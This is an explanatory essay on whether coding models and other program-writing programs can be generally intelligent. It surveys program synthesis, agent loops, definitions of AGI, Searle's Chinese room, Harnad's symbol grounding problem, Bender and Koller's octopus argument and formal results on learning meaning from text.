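# Can programs that write programs be generally intelligent, or do they only imitate human thought?

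## What does the objection say, and what are programs that write programs?

A program that writes programs is software whose output is other software. Engineers have built such systems since the early decades of computing. The best known today are coding models, which write, run and repair code when a person asks in ordinary English. They are language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict the next piece of text and often train further using rewards. Their success has revived an old argument about whether a machine can be intelligent or can only imitate people who are. In one informal version of the objection, sceptics call this a parlour trick. They argue that the machine took everything it seems to know from people and has no contact of its own with the world its words describe.

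Anthropic, the company that makes the model Claude, gives a hypothetical example of the kind of work the argument is about in the documentation for its coding agent. A programmer asks the model to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. (Tests are small programs that check whether the main program behaves as it should.) The model runs the tests with a command, and three fail. It opens the file and the tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again. All three pass, and the model reports that it has fixed the bug.

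The model itself only produces text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, divides work between the model and other software. Software converts the request into tokens, which are whole numbers that index entries in the model's vocabulary. The model produces more tokens, and the software converts them back into text. If the text requests a command, the harness, an ordinary program around the model, runs it and adds the output to the end of the prompt. The model then continues from the longer prompt. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another command.

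People contributed to several parts of this process. A person made the request, people probably wrote the faulty file and its tests, and other people designed the programming language. Codex also precedes the user's message with instructions from OpenAI, definitions of the available tools, and a note on which folders the model may change. The model itself was trained on text written mostly by people. People often do the final checking too. In an example from Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a person requests a "like" button, the model edits and tests the code, and the person then inspects the result and writes the next prompt.

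But the computer produced the report of three failed tests by running the code. No person wrote it, and different code would have produced a different report. The edit is harder to classify, because no person typed it but it may closely resemble thousands of repairs in the training text. Much of the dispute is about how to describe that edit.

### From program synthesis to coding models

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a specification, such as examples of inputs and outputs. Suppose 2 should give 5, 3 should give 7 and 10 should give 21. A simple synthesiser lists short formulas made from x, small numbers, addition and multiplication, tries each one on the examples, and stops at 2x + 1. The engineer chose the building blocks and the examples, and the search found the formula. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length, so trying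 them all soon becomes impractical.

Genetic programming replaces the list with something like natural selection. The computer generates random programs and scores each by how well it does on the examples. It keeps the better ones and breeds a new generation from them by making small random changes and swapping pieces between programs. After many generations, a program may appear that nobody designed and its owners struggle to read. People still write the scoring rule, but they don't need to supply any programs themselves.

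Coding models, by contrast, start from an enormous collection of text, including public code. Developers adjust the network's internal numbers until it predicts each next token well. They often then train it with rewards, which can strengthen whatever produced an answer that passed its tests. Users can describe the program they want in a sentence of English instead of a list of examples.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini shows what a human contributed to a much larger job. A compiler is itself a program that writes programs, since it translates code that people can read into instructions that a processor executes. In early 2026 Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write one for the language C from scratch. Working without internet access, they produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just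 under $20,000. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor.

Carlini set the goal, decided a few points of the design, and put most of the effort into tests and feedback. When all the agents got stuck on the same bugs while compiling Linux, Carlini brought in GCC, an established, human-written compiler. A new test compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler, so any failure could be traced to the files the agents' compiler had handled. The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one start-up stage on some machines, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that the compiler expert Chris Lattner was generally impressed. Lattner thought that AI coding automates implementation, which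 makes design and stewardship matter more.

A sceptic can fairly add that compilers are among the best documented programs. The agents had no internet access, but they were almost certainly trained on compiler textbooks and the source code of several compilers.

Opus 4.6 is no longer among the strongest public models. As of December 2026, those models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can work alone or in large teams, and mathematicians have made recent breakthroughs with the help of AI. Despite these results, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a Quanta Magazine podcast episode that covers the recent mathematics, still discusses whether a language model reasons or produces text that looks like reasoning. The guest, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell,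 calls AI an "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it.

### What "general intelligence" could mean

General intelligence is roughly the ability to learn and to solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems. Researchers who try to define it more precisely disagree about what to measure.

Some definitions of general intelligence count the tasks a system can do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, describes a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises this definition for leaving out physical tasks such as walking. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) turns the idea into a score for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which gives each broad ability an equal weight of 10 per cent and also leaves out physical tasks. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*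 (2026) criticises such definitions because a system with a very large collection of narrow skills can come close to meeting them without having the quality they were meant to capture.

The AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it started with, how much experience it has had and how hard the new tasks are. By this definition, two students who reach the same mark are not equally intelligent if one needed a week and the other a year. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that adding training data does little to meet this standard. It also warns that a high score on Chollet's tests, the ARC-AGI benchmarks, may show little more than a talent for the kind of abstract puzzle they contain.

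Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives this a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

π is the agent and μ is an environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle generate, provided total rewards stay bounded. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simpler environments get more weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Nobody can calculate K in general, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the measure as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for scoring real agents directly.

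The strength of the parlour-trick objection depends on the definition of intelligence. The source of an agent's skill doesn't matter under Legg and Hutter's definition or in a count of the tasks it can do. Legg and Hutter's "environment" can also be a folder of files as easily as a forest. Only under Chollet's definition does a system score lower for having needed a vast supply of human examples, so that definition best supports a critic who complains of borrowed knowledge. Even that critic would have to show by experiment that the system learns new things inefficiently.

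### The parlour-trick objection

The charge of imitation goes back to the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In its original form, as *The Timmy Trap* (Jenson, 2025) describes it, a judge chats by text with a human and a machine and tries to identify the machine. Modern versions often drop the human contestant, so the judge has nothing to compare the machine with. Jenson thinks people then fail as judges because they readily see humanity in almost anything. In the 1960s, many users of Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA believed they were talking to a person, though the program followed a list of if-then rules.

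*The LLMentalist Effect* (Bjarnason, 2023) takes this furthest, comparing chatbots to a psychic's cold reading, where vague statements feel specific because the listener supplies the meaning. This may explain a good deal about conversation, but it explains very little about code. Cold reading needs a willing listener, whereas whether a program passes its tests or a compiler can build Linux doesn't depend on what anyone believes. If coding models perform a trick, it must lie in how they produce working programs, and the objection needs other evidence to show that.

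"Parlour trick" is an informal label, and no canonical paper makes the whole objection, but parts of it appear in different sources. Jenson describes language models as trained "to recombine text written by other humans". The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, classes them as "synthetic media generating machines". A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) held that intelligence without a body, a society and emotions would be almost entirely unrelated to human intelligence.

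Two terms recur in these arguments. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol or an internal state to the thing it is about. Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad links the two in *Symbol Grounding and the Origin of Language* (2002), which argues that some words must be grounded in categories learned by sensing and acting.

Members of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, debated that view in 2013. One member called telms, a professional writer and student of applied linguistics, wrote that Harnad was "absolutely correct" that a machine would have to be a robot to understand language. Telms argued that without a body, a machine would define words by other words in an infinite regress. Words such as "this", "there" and "soon" depend on where speakers stand and what they point at. A robot can use its arm as a ruler,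 so the chain of definitions can end with something physical.

Other members challenged this. One had understood telms's explanation on a screen, without seeing anyone's gestures. telms answered that the reader was drawing on memories of past dealings with bodies. Another asked whether a simulated body in a simulated world would be enough. telms said it would not, and cited Terry Winograd, the creator of SHRDLU, an early program that moved blocks in a simulated world. Winograd had concluded that such simulations were not enough. When pressed on whether every possible mind needs a body to understand pointing words, telms wrote, "I couldn't possibly guess." That concession greatly weakens the argument, because recordings of people gesturing are evidence about people, and the objection has to hold for any intelligence.

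Put together from such statements, the objection runs as follows.

1. Everything a program-writing program seems to know came from its human makers or from text that people wrote.
2. Its symbols mean something only to people.
3. Nothing ties the system to the physical world.
4. A system of this sort can imitate intelligence but cannot have it.
5. So program-writing programs imitate intelligence without having it.

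Premises 1, 2 and 3 are the origin claim, the meaning claim and the contact claim. Premise 4 links these claims to the conclusion, but it is ambiguous. If it means that any one of them is enough to rule out intelligence, it excludes too much, because borrowed knowledge alone would disqualify most educated people. If it means that all three are needed, refuting any one of them defeats the argument.

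*The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, an essay on machine intelligence, offers a more sweeping reply. It argues that when two tasks reduce to each other, asking which one a machine is "really" doing is meaningless. Predicting the text of good programs and writing good programs seem to be such a pair. But the reduction has to work in both directions, and a model that perfectly predicts typical code will also predict typical mistakes.

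Any one of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. A student who learned all her chemistry from lectures and textbooks has only borrowed knowledge of it, but its terms mean something to her and she has a body. Now suppose that engineers use genetic programming on a walking robot, keeping whichever random programs carry it furthest. No one designed the winning gait, and motors and sensors connect the program to the physical world. But a number in its memory might still stand for "left leg raised" only to the engineer who reads the log. Some philosophers would say that the link to the leg is enough for meaning, but Harnad (2011) denies that passing even a robotic version of Turing's test entails understanding by definition. The contact claim can also hold alone. A program that learns an abstract board game by playing against itself may find moves no human knew. Its internal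 states may track the position and guide its play without anyone interpreting them. If that amounts to meaning, the program has it without any connection to the physical world beyond the computer it runs on.

None of this settles whether a machine feels anything. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues, who compared nine accounts of AGI in 2023, concluded that a system need not be conscious or sentient to qualify. A newborn baby, who presumably feels hunger, would score close to zero on a list of cognitive tasks. Some philosophers do make feeling part of understanding, so for them the claim about meaning is also a claim about consciousness. Another participant in the online symposium where Harnad discussed the robotic test said that a machine could use words meaningfully without feelings, but that feelings matter to whether something deserves moral concern.

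## Do a program's symbols mean anything without a human reader?

The word "fire" in a printed book has derived meaning, which is meaning that a symbol has only because someone interprets it. According to the meaning claim, everything inside a program is like this. Suppose a bank's program stores the number 50 under the name "balance". Customers take the number to stand for money, but the program would run the same way if a programmer renamed the variable "x7". A person's thought about fire seems different, because it is about fire whether or not anybody interprets it.

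### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known argument that a program's symbols mean nothing without a human reader is in the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle argued against "strong AI", the view that a computer running the right program literally understands things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that his argument also counts more broadly against functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever it is made of.

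Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. If you ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, though the story doesn't state this. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

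Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing such a program's work by hand in a locked room. People outside pass in a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first by shape. A third batch comes with more English rules, which specify the characters to pass back out. The people outside call the batches the script, the story and the questions, and they call what comes out the answers, but they don't tell Searle this. Eventually the answers are as good as a native speaker's. For comparison, they also pass in stories and questions in English, and Searle answers those by understanding them.

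Searle argues that he understands none of the Chinese, although he is running the program, and that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks. He concludes that running the program is not enough to produce understanding.

According to the systems reply, the person in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system does, including the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored characters. The person is only one part of it, like the processor in a computer. Searle answers that he could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. To the objection that the memorised program forms a second subsystem in his head, he replies that it is nothing like the one for English. The English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggle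 follows which. He adds that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, his stomach might count as understanding too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

Searle's answer to the systems reply assumes that if anything in his head understood Chinese, he would know about it. Suppose someone asks the man who has memorised the program whether he understands Chinese. He says no if the question is in English, but if it is in Chinese, he follows the rules and produces a fluent yes. Searle trusts the English answer, while a defender of the systems reply thinks the Chinese one counts as well, and neither has a neutral way to decide. Searle says he is embarrassed even to answer the systems reply because he finds it so implausible, but that only reports his intuition. His opponents have no better argument because, as he points out, their only reason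 for believing that something in him understands Chinese is that the answers are right, and whether right answers are enough is what the two sides disagree about.

Intuition is also a poor guide at this scale. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation per second would need more than 6,000 years. That doesn't refute Searle, since slowness alone shouldn't matter, but nobody has experience of such a process to help them judge whether it would involve understanding.

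The robot reply is to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle first notes that anyone who makes this reply concedes that understanding takes more than shuffling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. He therefore "want[s] to say" that the robot understands nothing. He is again inferring what the whole machine knows from what the person inside it knows, so anyone who rejected that inference in the first case will reject it here.

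Even if Searle's argument succeeds, it shows at most that running a program isn't enough for meaning. He agrees that machines can think, since people are machines of a kind, and that a digital computer could think, if the term covers anything that can be described as running a program, as a brain can. But he denies that anything could think *solely* because it runs the right program. He believes that understanding needs causal powers like those of the brain. He doesn't specify what these powers are, and he calls it an empirical question which other materials might have them. To conclude that a particular program's symbols mean nothing, a critic would also have to show that nothing else about the system, such as its history or its connections to other things, gives them meaning.

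### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) accepts Searle's conclusion and asks what else a system would need for its symbols to mean something. He defines a symbol system as a set of tokens with arbitrary shapes, which explicit rules combine by shape alone and which people can systematically interpret. He calls this interpretation "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads, as the interpretation of a book is.

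Harnad's example is a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unknown characters. Harnad thinks this is difficult for someone learning a second language. Codebreakers manage something similar, but they already know a language and have some idea what people write about. Harnad thinks it is impossible for someone with no first language, even with access to all of Chinese literature. He doesn't argue for the point about literature, though a whole literature holds far more information about how people use words than a dictionary does. Bender and Koller later made an argument about language models that is related to Harnad's.

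His solution is to learn some categories through the senses and build the others out of them. Take the word "zebra".

1. A child sees many horses. The brain forms internal copies of the shapes they cast on the retina, which is enough to tell whether two views are alike. It isn't enough to name anything, because views of horses shade into views of mules and donkeys.
2. By guessing and being corrected, the child learns which features separate horses from the animals that resemble them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could do this part. The word "horse" is now a label for whatever has those features.
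3. The child learns "stripes" in the same way.
4. Someone tells the child that a zebra is a horse with stripes. On a first trip to the zoo, the child can pick out the zebra without ever having seen one.

In Harnad's terms, "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". A learner who knows "horse" only as "a large hoofed animal that people ride", and knows those words only through further definitions, could repeat that a zebra is a horse with stripes but couldn't find a zebra. Harnad holds that some set of words must come from the senses, but "horse" doesn't have to be one of them. The learner's first idea of what a word refers to can also be wrong. Someone who learned "gold" from samples of fool's gold could discover the mistake later and still have been looking for gold all along.

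Language models don't fit this picture neatly. They are neural networks, and Harnad argued in 1990 that such networks are not symbol systems in his strict sense. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes a similar point about current models, and reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish several kinds of grounding where Harnad had one. But the networks Harnad proposed would connect names to objects by processing sensory input, and a model trained only on text receives only words.

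### How many words need direct contact?

Harnad later joined a team that tried to count the words a learner would have to ground directly. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define. In a three-word dictionary, for example, the definition of "big" might use "small", while the definitions of "small" and "huge" both use "big". Someone who knows none of these words can't learn any of them from the dictionary, because "big" and "small" lead only to each other. But someone who learns either "big" or "small" in some other way can work out the rest.

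From each of four real dictionaries, the researchers first removed the words that appear in no other word's definition, and repeated this until they could remove no more. The remaining words, which they call the kernel, made up about a tenth of the dictionary. They then searched the kernel for the smallest set of words whose removal would leave no circular definitions. No known method finds such a set quickly for every network. They found exact answers for the two smaller dictionaries and nearly optimal ones for the two larger after several days of computing.

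| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

For each dictionary, a learner who already knew about 1.5 per cent of the words or fewer could in principle learn all the others from their definitions. Each dictionary has many such sets of starting words, all equally small. Words in the kernel also tend to be more common than the rest, and people tend to learn them younger.

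These figures are rough because the analysis ignored grammar and word order and, according to *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025), used only the first definition of each word. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues also think that people probably keep learning words through a mix of experience and explanation all their lives, and that they almost certainly don't learn one small set through the senses and the rest from definitions.

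Still, as a rough estimate, the result suggests that a person can in principle learn nearly 99 per cent of a vocabulary from definitions once they know the rest. On Harnad's view, a machine would need direct experience of perhaps a thousand kinds of thing, not of everything it discusses. The study doesn't show that this experience must come through the senses. Its mathematics proves only that definitions alone can't break the circles, and the researchers acknowledge that they assume sensing and acting do.

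### Why language models do so well

Harnad uses two versions of Turing's test to separate talking from grounded talking, in which words are connected to the things they refer to. A system passes T2 if nobody can tell its conversation from a person's, on any subject and over a lifetime. T3 adds what people can do with their bodies, such as recognising and handling the things they talk about. T3 doesn't require every human sense. Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, learned enough categories through her remaining senses and her movements to learn the rest through language.

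By this standard, Harnad judges ChatGPT completely ungrounded in *Language writ large* (2025). It can't learn words directly, because it has no senses or limbs. It can't learn them indirectly either, because a definition helps only a learner who already has some grounded words. People can still learn from it, just as a student who knows the words in a chemistry textbook can learn chemistry from it even though the book understands nothing.

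Harnad offers nine "hunches" about why models talk so well. One is that the statements people make form a pattern on a very large scale. The sentence "the cat is on the mat" looks nothing like a cat on a mat, but the sum of what people do and don't say might resemble its subject matter in some way, and a model can process far more of it than any person could read. Another concerns how learning changes perception. People who learn a hard distinction, such as telling cancerous cells from healthy ones, come to see members of each group as slightly more alike and the two groups as further apart. Neural networks show a similar shift in their internal states. A third borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's suggestion that the rules common to all languages are limits on what people can think. If so, everything people write would reflect those limits.

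*Language writ large* is a dialogue between Harnad and GPT-4 and contains no experiment to test these ideas. The ideas are also in tension with Harnad's conclusion, because if large bodies of text resemble the world in some way, a model that learns the resemblance has learned something about the world. Harnad replies that the resemblance could limit what a model says but couldn't connect its words to anything except other words.

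In a later note, *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, Harnad says more bluntly that language models pass T2 by cheating, with "a superhuman database of crib notes". The charge makes sense given his aim of explaining how human thinking works, because crib notes can earn a good mark without explaining anything. But if the question is whether a system is intelligent, the notes matter only if the system fails on problems they don't cover.

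Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, side with Harnad and argue that models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because people have already put the meaning into the text they are trained on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests instead that a model's words are grounded if they have the right patterns of co-occurrence and those patterns arose in the right way. On that view, a causal chain from horses through human writers to the model could be enough to ground the model's word "horse". The Chinese room doesn't rule this out, because Searle asked only what the rules could do by themselves, not where they came from.

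Harnad also says that adding a camera and arms to a finished language model would not ground it, because grounding has to start with the senses and build up category by category. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio disagreed after hearing Harnad lecture. He thought the models already had "another kind" of understanding, and that developers could extend the same methods to sensing and probably to movement.

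### Can anyone observe meaning?

A critic can object that if two systems behave identically, nothing anyone could observe would show that one system's symbols mean something and the other's don't. Searle considers a version of this objection, which he calls the other minds reply. It says that we know other people understand things only from their behaviour, so we should also credit a computer with understanding if it behaves as well. He answers that the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. That is fair, since understanding could exist without anyone having a test for it, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether a given machine understands.

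In *Lost in the hermeneutic hall of mirrors* (1990), a reply to the AI researcher Michael Dyer, Harnad argues that programs are an exception to the rule that you normally can't check whether something has a mind without being that thing. A program can run on anything, including a person, so Searle can become the system and report that he understands no Chinese. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope". He rejects the suggestion that memorising the rules might create a second mind that Searle doesn't know about, saying that the only mental state it could cause is boredom, or perhaps a headache. But this assumes that the English-speaking half of the man can report on the whole system, which defenders of the systems reply question.

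The periscope also leads Harnad to disagree with Searle about robots. Sensing and moving are physical processes that can't run on just any physical system, so a person who receives characters from a camera isn't doing everything the robot does. Harnad therefore thinks the Chinese room argument works against a program that only converses but fails against a robot that passes T3.

Harnad says a simulated robot in a simulated world can't replace a real one in giving symbols meaning, because a simulated plane doesn't fly and a simulated furnace doesn't heat anything. The comparison works only if meaning is like flying. People who think programs can understand believe meaning is more like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform, because adding only requires the right pattern of inputs and outputs. Critics also object that Searle's argument would prove that neurons can't think.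 Harnad answers that this follows only if neurons work by manipulating symbols, which is the point in dispute.

Harnad's own test for meaning is T3, though even passing it wouldn't guarantee a mind. He also treats feeling as part of understanding, and holds that asking whether a system's meanings are its own is the same as asking whether it has a mind. This makes the claim that a program's symbols have no meaning of their own much less useful to someone arguing that programs can't be intelligent. In 1990 he wrote that grounding is a problem only for people who want to model minds. He saw no reason to demand that symbols have meanings of their own if ungrounded ones can produce all the intelligent performance that engineers want, though he suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robots.

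Some of a program's symbols also come closer to Searle's standard than others. In the example of the failing tests, the computer uses the name "auth.ts" to find a real file without anyone reading the name. Engineers set up this link, and Searle could answer that a person in the room might issue the same command without knowing that files exist. Still, if a model has received only text, its word "horse" has no such link to any horse.

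## Can a system learn what words refer to from human text alone?

A model trained on text alone is connected to horses only through the people who wrote the text. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a connection could make the model's word "horse" refer to horses.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system cannot learn what words refer to from human text alone. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and what people want to communicate, written as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that someone can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means getting from e to i, which can take some work. For example, someone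 who advises against inviting two "China trips" to the same party means two people who have just been to China. The intent always concerns something outside language, which can be a physical object or something non-physical, such as a bank account or a computer's file system.

In Bender and Koller's main illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and never sees the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit what came before. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. Finally a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon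 out of some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, and that its replies would sooner or later expose it.

The prediction about replies has not held up well. Bender and Koller sent A's plea to GPT-2, a language model of the time, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that later models often give plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults. In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) adds another pair of islanders, who are experts at fending off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. An octopus that listened to them for long enough could give A good advice without ever having seen a stick. Bender and Koller had anticipated the suggestion that more text would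 help. They answered that people constantly have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many exchanges. But that assumes the octopus can't combine what it has learned to answer a new message.

That leaves the claim about reference, which rests on three premises.

1. Meaning relates form to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data consist only of form.
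3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information to reconstruct the relation.

The conclusion depends on the premise about missing information. Without that premise, a learner might still work out the meanings, since people often learn about one kind of thing from evidence of another. For example, astronomers can tell what a star is made of from its light. But this works only because chemists have studied the light from the same elements on Earth, and Bender and Koller could reply that a language model has no comparable samples of what words refer to.

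Bender and Koller support the premise with a thought experiment. Suppose a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on the website GitHub, but never sees what any program does when it runs. Someone then asks it to run a program and give the output. They call this test ridiculous, because the training data includes nothing about how to run programs. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify the output a piece of code should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. They don't explain why the learner couldn't work out for itself what the tests are, given that this would help it predict the code.

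Their evidence from child development is also weaker than it looks. Dutch-speaking children who watched German television didn't learn German, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds by listening to a live speaker but not by watching television. Television gave these children pictures along with the speech but no interaction with another person, so the studies are weak evidence about how much information a text contains.

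Bender and Koller say their argument doesn't apply to systems that train on more than predicting text, such as on reading tests that specify how one passage relates to another. The argument therefore covers only the first stage of most chatbots' training.

### What true statements can teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) expressed the dispute about Java mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They start from the fact that programmers usually write tests they expect to pass. If a file contains "x = 3; assert x == 3", a reader can guess that x and 3 have the same value at that point. Sentences such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" give similar clues, as long as people mostly say true things.

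In the mathematical model, the learner gets an ideal version of these clues. It can question an oracle, an imaginary source that is never wrong. Each question names two expressions and the text around them, and the oracle answers whether the two have the same value there, but not what that value is. The learner must use the answers to give every expression a code. A judge, a separate program with no access to the oracle, then receives two codes and a context and decides whether the expressions have the same value in that context. If the judge can always be right, the learner has achieved what Merrill and colleagues call emulation.

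They prove that emulation is possible for any strongly transparent language, which is one where each expression has the same value wherever it can validly occur. Simple arithmetic is an example. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and asks the oracle whether each one has the same value as the expression. The position of the first match becomes the expression's code.

Suppose the list begins 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. To encode 2 + 2, the learner asks whether it equals each string in turn. The first yes is for 4, the fifth string, so the code is 5. Likewise, 1 + 3 gets the code 5 and 2 + 3 gets the code 6. By comparing the codes, the judge can determine that 2 + 2 equals 1 + 3 but not 2 + 3. The learner has found out which sums are equal without learning that they have anything to do with quantities. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning consists of identifying things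 in the world, a system with only text can't have it. Their theorems are about a weaker achievement, reproducing the relations between meanings.

Most languages aren't strongly transparent. In a program, x can be 2 in one place and 7 in another, and in English "she" can refer to different people. Merrill and colleagues therefore construct a family of languages for which emulation is impossible. The programs in these languages print either True or the result of checking whether n < M. The number n appears in the text of each program, but M is hidden. M is fixed within each language but differs between languages, and in one language it is infinite. The judge has to decide when "n < M" has the same value as True.

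Suppose M is infinite, so that "n < M" is always true. The learner asks the oracle about n = 3, n = 50 and n = 1,000, gets the answer "same" each time, and produces its codes. It would have received the same answers and produced the same codes if M had been 1,001. But if n is 1,001, "n < M" is true in the first language and false in the second. Since the codes are identical, the judge must get one of the two languages wrong. If the learner asks more questions, the same problem arises at a higher number.

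The proof is valid, but it depends on a very strict standard. Emulation is impossible only because the judge has to be right in infinitely many cases. As Merrill and colleagues note, if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, about 20 questions are enough. A person who ran a thousand of these programs on a real computer and then had to predict all the others would also fail, unless someone revealed M. The theorem therefore looks more like a limit on learning from finite evidence than on learning from text.

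Real training is harder than this in some ways. A model learning from a fixed collection of text can't choose its questions, and some of what people write is false. The meaning of English words such as "that" also often depends on surroundings the text doesn't record. In other ways real training is easier, because text contains definitions and explanations as well as plain assertions, and nobody expects a speaker to be right every time. Merrill and colleagues think a similar limit probably applies to natural language, but say they have proved nothing about it. Their result shows that this kind of learner fails on some languages without strong transparency, but it doesn't show that Python or English is one of them.

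*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) relaxes the strict standard by counting approximate success, and it puts bounds on how well a reader could recover meaning from a representation of the text. Here, "meaning" is what a speaker means on a particular occasion. The paper concludes that models trained only on text shouldn't serve as a theory of how people work out meaning in natural conversation, because the context is missing. If someone says "It's freezing in here" and a friend gets up to shut the window, a transcript of the words doesn't mention the window. But a model can miss such a hint and still have learned what "window" usually refers to.

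### Meaning as a role

According to Gubelmann, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) hold that meaning is possible without reference to anything outside language. In their view, a concept's meaning comes from its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts. They take the performance of language models as evidence that the models have learned such roles.

The word "and" fits this account well. Anyone who knows that "A and B" follows from A and B together, and that A and B each follow from "A and B", arguably knows the whole meaning of "and". Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this for logical words but think it works for very few others. It is harder to apply to "left" and "right", because almost everything in a dictionary's entry for one has a mirror image in the entry for the other. A reader can also learn from text that most people are right-handed, but that helps only if the reader can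 find out which hand most people use.

This reply does without reference altogether, so it doesn't need borrowed reference. A student who has learned from a book how quarks combine to form protons knows part of the role of "quark", and on Piantadosi and Hill's view that is already meaning. But a word can have a role without referring to anything. Eighteenth-century chemists, for example, had an elaborate theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, but no such substance exists.

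In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé object that people's concepts get their roles from perception, action and social life, while a model learns only the traces these leave in text. They are right that the roles have different origins. But if a model has learned a role well enough to draw the right conclusions, those conclusions are no worse for having come from text.

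### Reference inherited from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) defend the claim that language models' words can refer to things. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* describes their argument as resting on the natural histories of the strings a model trains on, which people have used to refer to things. On this view, what a word refers to depends on links between the thing and the community that uses the word, not on what each speaker has seen or believes.

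The philosopher Saul Kripke's example of Giuseppe Peano shows why it is plausible that a system could learn what words refer to from human text alone. Many people believe only one thing about Peano, that he discovered the axioms of arithmetic that carry his name. In fact, Richard Dedekind discovered them earlier. If "Peano" referred to whoever fitted the description, these people would be talking about Dedekind without knowing it. Kripke held that they are talking about Peano, even though their only belief about him is false, because they got the name from others, who got it from others, in a chain that goes back to the man himself. Koch (2025) argues that language models can inherit the reference of proper names, and of some general terms, in a similar way.

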